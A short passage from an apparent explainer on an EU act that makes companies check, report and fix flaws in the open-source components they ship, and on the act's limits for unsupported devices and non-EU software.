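The act puts more of the responsibility on companies that build open-source code into their products. They must check the components they use, report any flaw they find to the component's maintainer, and repair it in their own product. If they write a fix, they must share the code with the maintainer where appropriate. A paid engineer could then do some of the work that now waits for a volunteer. The maintainer would still have to review and release the fix, and the act doesn't require companies to pay for that work.

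The act can't protect users of products whose makers have closed or stopped supporting them, and devices already in use will take years to replace. It also has no effect on software sold only outside the EU. But if a manufacturer removes a flaw before release, no attacker can exploit it, including one with a stolen account, a jailbreak or an open-weight model.
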